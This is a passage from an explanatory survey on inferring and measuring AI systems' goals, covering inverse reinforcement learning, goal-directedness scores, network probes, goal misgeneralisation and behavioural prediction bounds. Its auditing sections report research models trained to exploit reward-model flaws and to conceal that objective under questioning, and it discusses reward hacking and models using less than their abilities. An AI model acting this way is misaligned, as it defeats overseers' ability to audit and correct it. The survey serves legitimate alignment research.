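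Experiments can help identify an agent's limits as well as its goals. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes how to choose environments that reveal the most about the constraints on an agent's planning. In the corridor, the observer would place a valuable parcel just inside or just outside the distance they think the robot can search.

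### Attempts on language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. One way to test a method is to train a model on a known reward function and see whether the method recovers it. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. They then looked for a reward function that scored the trained model's non-toxic outputs above toxic outputs from before training. The recovered functions classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one.

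When Joselowitz and colleagues used the recovered reward to train the smaller model again, it produced toxic text about as rarely as under the original reward (4.05% of outputs on one benchmark against 4.19%, compared with 5.59% before either training). However, the algorithm received examples already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, so the test did not require it to identify toxicity as the relevant feature. Eight versions of the smaller model's reward function all performed well, but some mainly penalised toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. The researchers see this variety as a strength because a developer can pick the version that suits the task, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the model itself is pursuing.

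Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compared a model's responses before and after training on human feedback. They assumed a version of the noisy-choice model in which training makes a response more likely the more reward it earns:

P_after(response) ∝ P_before(response) · exp(R(response)/β).

If training made one response three times as likely and left another unchanged, the first must have earned β ln 3, or about 1.1β, more reward. The reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones. New models trained on them had win rates within two percentage points of 50% against the originals. Beigi and colleagues then broke the reward into components and looked for those unusually high on known examples of reward hacking, such as padding an answer because the grader scores longer answers higher. These components identified hacked outputs with more than 90% precision.

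This is a promising way to find out what a training process rewarded. Beigi and colleagues concede that several reward functions can produce the same policy, and claim only that theirs explains the change in behaviour. The planner in their equation is the training process, and the method works so well because developers know roughly how training turns rewards into behaviour. But because the planner is the training process and not the model, the reconstructed reward would be the same for a model that seeks reward and for one that pads its answers out of habit.

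*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) describes a method that estimates a probability distribution over a model's possible objectives and narrows it with more evidence. The method also flags unfamiliar prompts for which the inferred objective is unreliable. A distribution is better than a single confident answer, but even a narrow one can favour the wrong objective if the assumed planner is wrong, as the ten trips to the near parcel showed.

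Results are weaker when the model acts as an agent and has not been trained on a known reward for the task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) says that the usual assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning are unlikely to hold for such agents. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried inverse reinforcement learning on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine grid, moving left, right, up or down at each step. They inferred a value for each state from the model's choices, assuming that it chooses noisily and compares only the states one step away.

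The inferred values predicted 29.2% of new actions when the model had to answer at once and 45.2% when it could reason first, compared with 25% for guessing. (The two figures come from separate value functions based on different internal activations, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of reasoning.) When Okcu and colleagues fitted the same kind of value function to the choices of a perfect planner, they recovered much more of the structure of the task, so the method is probably not the only reason for the low scores. In three cases they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and then walked into it. An observer who assumed perfect planning would have to conclude that the model wanted to stay where it was.

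## Measuring how far a system is directed at a goal

When gpt-oss-20b walks into a wall it has just described, it may not be trying to reach the goal square, or it may be trying and failing. This problem, called the capability confound, arises whenever a system does badly, because failing at a goal looks much like not having it. Success can also mislead, because some goals are so easy that a system will reach them by accident. Researchers have tried to address both problems by measuring goal-directedness, the degree to which pursuing a given goal explains what a system does.

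### Predicting better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal if attributing one helps to predict its behaviour. Their method needs the system's policy or a record of its runs, a utility function U, and an environment in which the researcher can try out other policies. The researcher predicts each action with the noisy-choice model, picks the β that predicts best, and compares the result with guessing. For a single choice among n actions, the score is

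MEG = max over β of E[ln p_β(a)] − ln(1/n),

where a is the action the system takes, p_β(a) is the probability that the model gave to that action, and E is the average over the system's behaviour. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. Of all the policies that achieve a given expected utility, the noisy-choice model is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal.

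Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best β is ln 2, which makes the model predict the right move with a probability of 0.8. Then

- the model's average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50;
- guessing gives ln ½ ≈ −0.69;
- so MEG ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

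A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because the best β halves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could put a minus sign on this mouse's score instead.

We can treat each of the delivery robot's trips as one choice between the parcels, with the robot starting equally often from all six positions. If U is the value of the parcel, the noisy-choice model must give the far parcel the same probability from every position. The robot fetches that parcel from half of the positions, so the best prediction is 50% and the robot scores 0, as if it chose at random. If U ranks shorter trips higher, the robot always makes the best choice and scores 0.69. The robot scores 0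 for parcel value because its search is short, not because value plays no part in its choices.

The score depends on the starting positions as well as the goal. A tester who used only the right half of the corridor would get a score of 0.69 for parcel value, and so would a tester who used only the left half, because a robot that always fetches the worse parcel is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues accept that scores can change with the situations a system meets, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early step leads them to different places. They treat MEG as a measure of the evidence that the chosen variables provide, so a low score need not mean that the system lacks a goal.

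A researcher who isn't testing for a particular goal can define MEG as the highest score across a class of utility functions. The class has to exclude utility functions that refer to the system's own actions. Otherwise, as in Shah's argument, every deterministic policy will get the maximum score. For the same reason, a researcher would learn little from measuring how far a language model is directed at the text it writes.

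Even with a sensible class of utility functions, the best-scoring goal can be narrower than the true one. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal agents in a windy grid beside a cliff, and widened the goal from one square to as many as four. The agents' scores for the true goal fell, because more policies would reach a wider goal by luck. Their scores for the best-fitting utility function stayed higher, because an optimal agent heads for the nearest goal squares and so behaves like an agent whose goal is only those squares.

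MEG also doesn't reliably distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, it scores at least as high for the step as for the outcome, allowing any utility function over each. For example, a robot that can please customers only through what it delivers will score at least as high for deliveries as for pleasing customers. This helps testers, who don't have to follow the consequences far into the future, but they can't tell from the score whether the robot would stop delivering if customers stopped caring.

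### Agent or device

Sometimes a system's behaviour has a simple explanation that involves no goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the two kinds of explanation directly. In their terms, a device reacts to what it senses by a fixed rule, perhaps with some errors, while an agent chooses actions that serve a goal. The input is a record of the system's path, and the output is the probability that it is an agent. If the observer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

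P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)].

Each term on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices. In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four balloons. An agent's goal could be any of the four balloons, and the agent took a wrong step some unknown fraction of the time. Devices chose each step based on what was directly in front of them and which way they had last moved, which allows 4^24 rules. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of each probability, so lower numbers mean a better explanation.

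| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changing balloons halfway | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

If a system goes straight to a balloon, it is about 940 times as likely to be an agent as a device. The slow path also counts as an agent's, which is encouraging because a system can then be attributed a goal even if it is rather bad at reaching it.

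The path that changed balloons looks like a device's only because the observer assumed that agents never change goals. When Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes, the figure for the agent explanation fell from 92.1 to 30.3, and the path was classified as an agent's. The observer gives the random path a 92% probability of being a device's, but both explanations fit it poorly. An observer who gave each of the four directions a probability of one quarter would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better (lower) than the figure for either explanation.

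A different problem arises if the observer considers every computable device and weights each by program length, as AIXI weights its hypotheses. One of the devices will then be a program that simulates the agent, so the observer can favour the agent explanation over the device explanation by at most a fixed factor, however long the system acts sensibly. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, which weakens this effect.

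They call their definition of agency relative because the result depends on the observer's assumptions, and it concerns only the best explanation of the behaviour. One of their examples is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. Even so, "it wants to win" is a much shorter description of it than a list of its weights. Similarly, the robot that searches and the one that follows a list of positions would get the same probability of being agents.

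### What the model could have done

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, attack the capability confound more directly. They measure a model's abilities separately and ask how fully it uses them on a larger task. Their score is

GD = (actual − random) / (potential − random).

Here "actual" is the model's average result, "random" is the average result of choosing actions at random, and "potential" is the best average result that a system with the same abilities could get. A score of 1 means the model uses its abilities fully, even if it does the task imperfectly.

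In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. Measurements are typically off by 10% of the block's height, but the model can measure as often as it likes. To find the model's potential, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks that looked tallest.

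Suppose there are four blocks. Two chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 cm, and the two tallest have an average combined height of 17 cm. If the simulated builder averages 16.8 cm and the model averages 16.2 cm, the builder beats random choice by 1.8 cm and the model beats it by 1.2 cm, so the model's score is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

In another task, the model was told each block's height and had to divide the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height. In a third, it had to build these towers by moving blocks, while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with an extract from Wikipedia. The last task combined the earlier ones, so the model had to measure, plan and build. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three, four or five blocks, with 30 runs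 of each task for each number of blocks.

Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, and their apparent shortfalls on the tower-measuring and combined tasks were within the margin of error. All eight models took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but they did no better than other models when they also had to choose the towers. These systems are far behind today's, so the ranking matters less now than the method.

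In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built poor towers without taking them. It evidently knew what to do and could have taken the extra measurements, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for the result. Everitt and colleagues also tested whether longer conversations caused the poor performance by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below its potential.

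A low score may still reflect a competing goal. Developers often train models to answer briefly and finish promptly, and a model that weighs brevity against accuracy may stop measuring early. Everitt and colleagues accept this and claim only to measure how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. They also assume models try harder on the small tests than on the large task. A model that held back on the small tests too would seem less able than it is, so its score would be too high.

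The tester also has to decide what counts as an ability. Over its six starting places, the delivery robot earns 2 on average, and so would a robot that stepped left or right at random. If the tester thinks the robot could run a better program on its hardware, the robot's potential is 3 and its score is 0. If the tester counts the robot's whole planning procedure as a limit on its ability, the robot's potential is also 2, and its score is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

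### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* both tests a model's behaviour and examines its network. The researchers gave gpt-oss-20b a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one step at a time. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. They then compared each step with the optimal steps found by a standard search algorithm.

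The share of optimal steps fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in mazes. One would expect this pattern from a limited planner trying to reach the goal, but a model relying on habits that only suit easy grids could also produce it.

To test whether the model relied on crude habits, such as a preference for moving right, the researchers changed the grids without changing their difficulty. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, swapped its rows with its columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. This is evidence against such habits, because a preference for moving right would help in some grids and hurt in their mirror images.

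A useless key had more effect on the model's behaviour. In one grid, the model needed a key to open a locked door that blocked the way, and it reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it collected the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal steps were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs.

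The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, the instruction to reach the goal doesn't completely override what the model learned in training. The rate at which it reached the goal would not reveal this, because a detour on an easy grid rarely stops the model from getting there. When the two routes are equally short, counting optimal steps would not reveal the preference either, because both routes are optimal.

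### Reading maps and plans from the network

A model can pursue the goal and still take a wrong step if it represents the grid incorrectly. To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). The probes predicted whether each square contained the model, the goal, a wall or nothing.

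A probe with a hidden layer identified about 70% of squares correctly. On 11 × 11 grids it identified 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. The hidden-layer probe was good at finding the general area of the model and the goal, but it often marked neighbouring squares as well. Its best guess for the position of either was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. It was less accurate at identifying walls.

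The researchers then worked out which steps would have been optimal if the decoded map had been accurate. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that inaccurate representations explain a substantial part of the model's failures, so those failures need not indicate a lack of goal-directedness.

This is a good way to approach the capability confound, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Even a badly wrong map would make some wrong steps look right by chance. Also, 82.5% of the model's steps were optimal on the decoded maps, averaged over grid sizes, compared with about 87% on the real grids. If the decoded maps accurately recorded what the model believed, they should predict its steps better than the real grids do. The researchers attribute the lower figure to their rule of choosing a single position each for the model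 and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more steps than the real grids, but extra candidates also give a step more chances to count as right.

They also tried to decode the model's next ten steps at once. Their best decoder got the first step right 66.5% of the time from activations recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% from activations recorded before. Guessing would give 25%. The earlier activations were better for longer plans, giving the first five steps correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The accuracy of the decoded maps dropped from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. Reasoning seems to leave the network with less information about the grid as a whole and more about the next step.

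A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers took activations from a run in which the model or the goal was somewhere else and copied them into the original run. Copying them at a single layer never changed the chosen step in 456 attempts, but copying them at all layers together could. The information therefore affects the model's choices, but no one has shown that it does so where the probes read it.

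Examining the network can help to distinguish a false belief from a missing goal, which behaviour alone often can't do. Behavioural tests are still needed, because a model that aimed to avoid the goal square would also have to represent where the square was.

### Looking for a planted objective

In the grid study, the researchers told the model its goal. Auditors of a real system may have to find a goal that nobody intended, and their answer is hard to check unless someone already knows the goal. So in 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

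The planted objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training on human feedback. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the experiment's model from Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

1. They trained it on invented documents describing about 50 flaws, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or encourage people to vote.
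2. They trained it to prefer answers that exploited these flaws, leaving out five of them.
3. They trained it to conceal what it was doing under questioning.

The second stage also made the model exploit the five flaws that the researchers had left out. This is better evidence of a general objective than any number of the trained cases, because a model that had learned only separate habits would not be expected to extend them to other flaws. It isn't conclusive, since the documents also described those five flaws, and the model may have learned to do whatever they described.

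After the third stage, automated questioning almost never got the model to confess, even when the questioner knew the secret. Asking it to write the user's side of the conversation no longer revealed anything. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into features that people may be able to interpret. One feature was active when the model exploited many different flaws and when it processed the documents describing them. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and nobody audited this copy of the model, so it isn't clear that an investigator would have understood the feature.

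AuditBench made such tests easier to repeat by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. It includes 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a tendency to flatter. Claude made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any was right. Even by this generous standard, it succeeded in only 35.5% of runs when limited to ordinary chat.

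The most useful tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another AI write many varied openings, gave them to the target model as plain text without the usual chat format, and collected the continuations. Tools for examining the network generally helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. No tool added more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and whose training explicitly penalised confessions.

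The investigator often had the evidence but still gave the wrong answer. For example, one model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of earlier conversations described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that steering a model towards honesty could make it admit to faults it didn't have, which misled the investigator. The investigator succeeded 22.3% of the time with that tool, well below its success rate with chat alone.

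These results probably don't carry over directly to goals that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces in a network than a goal that emerged gradually. Many of the planted behaviours are also closer to habits than goals. An auditor who finds that a model always flatters people still doesn't know whether the model does so to achieve something.

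### Is there anything objective to measure?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score describes how well a system fits the model a researcher has chosen for it, rather than a property of the system itself.

Much of their case concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, some ingredient of it or an end to its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time. A researcher can always add another condition to a goal and has to decide where to stop. This problem arose in MacDermott and colleagues' cliff experiment, where the highest score went to a narrower goal than the one the agents had.

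Rajcic and Søgaard also describe cases in which pursuing a goal makes no difference to behaviour. If there is no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese can do nothing about it. If the mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it runs, we can't tell from its movements whether it wanted to fall in. MEG gives a score of 0 when a system can't affect the outcome, but every policy would get that score, so it doesn't distinguish a mouse that wants the cheese from one that doesn't. Everitt and colleagues' formula gives no score in these cases, because potential and random performance are the same.

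Goal-directedness is harder to measure when other agents are involved. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, and the first sees the second walk away from it. The second may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To tell which, the first has to model the second, which may be modelling the first. Researchers can analyse such cases with game theory, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions and require further assumptions about what each mouse knows.

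Rajcic and Søgaard are not satisfied with looking inside a system, because different networks can pursue the same goal by different internal means. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, though they acknowledge that the classifier itself may be at fault. The experiment also tested raw weights across many separately trained networks, while the probes of gpt-oss-20b read the activations of a single network and located the goal square approximately.

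They add that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse may search for cheese while representing it only as something yellow, and an astronaut heading for the Evening Star is heading for Venus whether or not she knows it. A probe that found "something yellow" would capture the mouse's whole internal representation of its goal but miss that the goal is cheese.

A defender of the measures can grant most of this. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but two people who agree on the frame should measure the same speed. Similarly, anyone who fixes the six starting places and the utility function will give the delivery robot a MEG of 0 for parcel value and 0.69 for short trips. These numbers can be used to predict further trips from the same places. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools in this way, if researchers state their assumptions and use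 the measures only in suitable settings.

An experimenter could answer many of these questions about the mouse. To learn whether it wants any cheese or only mozzarella, one can offer it cheddar. No experimenter can test every possible refinement of a goal, but predicting what the mouse will do in a particular kitchen only requires distinguishing the refinements that would lead to different behaviour there.

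The reply is less convincing when someone uses a score from one setting to predict behaviour in another. Everitt and colleagues offer some support for such predictions. Their ranking of models stayed roughly the same across the four tasks and largely matched how willing the models were to rebuild a tower that kept falling. But all of these tests involved stacking or measuring blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say that establishing the score's predictive power would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

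## Predicting behaviour in new situations from an attributed goal

In situations a tester has already observed, a record of what the system did predicts its behaviour as well as any goal does. Attributing a goal is useful only if it also helps predict behaviour in situations the record doesn't cover, so the attribution has to be tested there. Some rival goals differ only in cases the system can't process, as with the robot that has a four-digit counter, but others lead to different behaviour as soon as the surroundings change. Such a change, from the situations in which researchers trained or observed a system to those it meets later, is called a distribution shift.

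### Keys and chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to play a maze game in which it needed a key for each chest. It was rewarded for opening chests but not for collecting keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

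Suppose a training maze has 3 keys and 10 chests. Every key is worth fetching, so an agent that also likes keys for their own sake behaves almost exactly like one that cares only about chests. An observer who watched only the training would have good reason to say that the agent wanted to open chests, but could not easily tell whether it also liked keys. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that cares only about chests needs three keys, while one that also likes keys makes long detours for the other seven.

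Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. An agent that bumped into walls in the test mazes would be showing incompetence rather than goal misgeneralisation.

The goal of collecting keys predicts the detours, but it isn't quite right either, because the agent sometimes spent the rest of a game trying to reach keys it already had, which were shown in the corner of the screen. An ideal agent that wanted keys would have no reason to do this. The agent may have learned just to head for anything that looks like a key, and to visit chests now and then.

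The problem extends beyond these small game-playing agents. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training an agent in any environment that fits more than one goal may result in goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returns to keys and chests and sorts mazes by whether they distinguish the two goals. Most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests do, and most with 3 keys and 10 chests don't. Its remedy, minimax regret, is to train the agent to minimise its largest shortfall from the best achievable score in any maze. An agent that chases spare keys falls short in mazes that have a lot of them, so this training should concentrate on the mazes that expose the mistake, provided developers can generate them.

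### What an observer can rule out

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal can fail to predict what it will do, because its choice also depends on what it believes about the new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far past behaviour narrows down the possibilities. They make these assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it had a causal world model, which covers the effects of its own decisions and of other changes to the environment. It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to this model.
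- The agent's beliefs about the results of each decision in the training environment are correct. Bellot and colleagues call such an agent grounded.
- The observer knows the utility function, which runs from 0 to 1, and has data on the results of every decision in training.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. The utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. In training, 40% of patients had normal blood pressure. All of these patients recovered under treatment 1, and half recovered under treatment 0. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which makes everyone's blood pressure normal. Which treatment will the AI choose?

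For the 40% whose blood pressure would have been normal anyway, the drug changes nothing, so the AI expects the same results as before. The other 60% are the difficulty. They may differ from the first group in other ways, such as fitness, and the training data don't show how they would respond if a drug made their blood pressure normal. The AI could believe that none of them would recover, or all of them. Its expected utility is therefore

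- between 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 for treatment 1;
- between 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for treatment 0.

The AI's preference gap, its expected utility for treatment 1 minus that for treatment 0, could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 or as high as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out the AI choosing either treatment. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that fit all the training data. In one, 80% of patients on the drug recover under treatment 1 and 20% under treatment 0. In the other, 40% recover under treatment 1 and 80% under treatment 0.

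Here is the general rule for simple cases like this one, where the AI knows nothing else about the patient and its decision doesn't affect blood pressure. Let q be the share of training cases in which the new condition already held. Let g₁ and g₀ be the shares of all cases in which the condition held and the patient recovered, under treatments 1 and 0. The observer can be sure that the AI will prefer treatment 1 if and only if

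g₁ − g₀ > 1 − q.

Suppose 80% of the training patients had normal blood pressure, and that treatment 1 cured all of them while treatment 0 cured a quarter of them. Then g₁ − g₀ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This is more than 1 − q = 0.2, so the preference gap is at least 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and the observer can rule out treatment 0.

Since g₁ can't be larger than q, the condition can be met only if q is above one half. In the original example q was 0.4, so the observer could not have ruled out a treatment however lopsided the training results were.

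Bellot and colleagues also consider shifts that the observer understands less well. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, its past behaviour places no limit on its preference gap, which can be anything from −1 to 1. Data from several environments narrow this range, as does knowledge of the causal structure.

These bounds allow every world model that fits the data, including very contrived ones. In practice, an observer will find some world models more plausible than others and can use that to make better predictions. But those predictions depend on a judgement about how the AI thinks that does not come from the behavioural data.

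### When the agent is only roughly competent or rational

The bounds become looser when the assumptions hold only approximately. The table shows the lower bound on each preference gap for the medical AI under different assumptions. An observer can rule out a treatment only if the lower bound on the other treatment's advantage is above zero.

| Assumption | Advantage of treatment 1 | Advantage of treatment 0 |
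|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs, known utility | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Beliefs off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| AI counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| No known link between recovery and the AI's utility | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the AI can misplace up to a tenth of the probability in its beliefs about each treatment. Bellot and colleagues estimated these figures by random sampling, which can miss the worst case. Calculating the worst case directly gives −0.6 and −0.9.

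The last two rows concern an AI that pursues its own version of the goal, as the maze agent did. Past behaviour still provides some information if the observer knows that the AI's version usually agrees with the intended one in training, but none if the observer knows nothing about how the two are related. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes a similar criticism of the main results, which take the agent's utility function as given and fixed. An observer who treated the reward for chests as the maze agent's utility function would have calculated precise bounds for an agent with a different goal.

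For agents that only roughly maximise expected utility, Bellot and colleagues add a margin λ. The agent reliably rejects a decision only if another is better by more than λ. In the example where 80% of patients had normal blood pressure, the guaranteed gap was 0.4, so the observer can still rule out treatment 0 if λ is 0.3, but not if it is 0.5.

This suits an agent that has trouble telling similar options apart, but not the delivery robot, which walks away from a parcel worth 3 to fetch one worth 1. If we rescale the values so that the far parcel, the more valuable one, is worth 1, the robot gives up two-thirds of a unit, so the margin λ would have to be at least 2/3. With a margin that large, an observer could rule out very little, even in the right half of the corridor, where the robot chooses perfectly.

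### Whether an AI thinks it is being fair

Bellot and colleagues also ask what an AI's behaviour can show about its own view of its decisions. They count a decision as fair to someone if its expected utility would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Suppose the medical AI correctly expects 70% of its female patients to recover. It could believe that anywhere from none to all of these patients would have recovered if they had been men, so the change in the expected recovery rate could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3.

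Whatever the recovery rate is, this range has a width of 1 and includes zero. So nobody can show from behaviour alone that an AI considers its decision unfair, or that it considers the decision even approximately fair. This limits what we can infer about the AI's beliefs, but a hospital can still check whether men and women recover at different rates.

The paper's theorem lets an observer put bounds on the harm an AI expects to cause, although the introduction groups harm with fairness as something that nobody can infer from behaviour. By the paper's definition, a decision harms a patient if the patient would have done better under the alternative. Suppose a grounded AI chooses a treatment that cures 60% of patients when the alternative would cure 70%. It must believe that at least 10% of patients would have recovered only under the alternative, because the alternative's cure rate is 10 percentage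 points higher. It can't believe this of more than 40%, because the other 60% recover under the chosen treatment. An observer therefore knows that the AI expects to harm between 10% and 40% of patients.

### Extracting a world model from an agent

Predictions from an attributed goal depend heavily on the agent's world model, so it would help to know what that model contains. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that we can learn a great deal about how an environment works from an agent's choices if the agent is good at enough different tasks.

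The proof concerns an agent that receives a goal as an instruction. A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest list. The agent can be imperfect. It has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Researchers call this kind of shortfall regret. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change.

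The tester offers the agent a choice whose best option depends on the probability the tester wants to know. Suppose a robot's wheels sometimes slip on a ramp, so that each attempt to climb it succeeds with probability p. The tester gives the robot the goal of either pressing button A and then succeeding in at most k of the next ten attempts, or pressing button B and then succeeding in more than k. If p is 0.7, the chance of at most six successes is about 35%, so a good agent presses B when k is 6. The chance of at most seven is about 62%, so it presses A when k is 7. The tester can estimate that p is about 0.7 from the value of k at which the agent switches, without watching the robot climb.

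Richens and colleagues prove that the error in such an estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = ½, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error is at most 0.07. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the maximum error is 0.22 at that depth, but 0.07 at a depth of 901. Even a poor agent must therefore have picked up accurate information about its environment if it has some success with very long tasks.

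The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If p is 0.001, with the same failure rate of 0.1 and depth of 101, the error can be almost five times as large as p, so the agent may have learned nothing about the event. This is a problem for safety testing because many of the accidents that testers worry about are rare.

The guarantee also doesn't hold for agents that only pursue immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues construct an agent of this kind that chooses optimally whatever the value of a given transition probability, so that probability can't be inferred from its choices.

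They tested a version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The average error was still low, and it fell as agents became able to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem gives. This is encouraging, although a 20-state environment is tiny compared with anything a language model deals with.

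### Agents that toss coins or can't see

The original proof doesn't cover agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to both, provided that the failure rate δ is below ½. An agent with a failure rate of ½ could choose between buttons A and B by tossing a coin. It would succeed half the time, since one of the two outcomes must happen, and its choices would reveal nothing about p. Below that limit the method works, but less precisely. For p = ½, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the largest possible error rises from 0.07 to 0.12.

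The result holds even if the agent sees nothing. The goals concern the true state of the world, so a blind agent can achieve them by wandering at random for long enough, without knowing that it has succeeded. Its only real decision is which button to press first, and it has to know p to choose well. Cifuentes points out that this might not work if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, and that an agent would not need to know the underlying world if its goals concerned only what it observes.

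In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav offer an alternative for Markov decision processes that the agent can only partly observe (POMDPs). They assume the tester can repeatedly reset the environment, and they recover a model that predicts the agent's observations.

### A world model is not a goal

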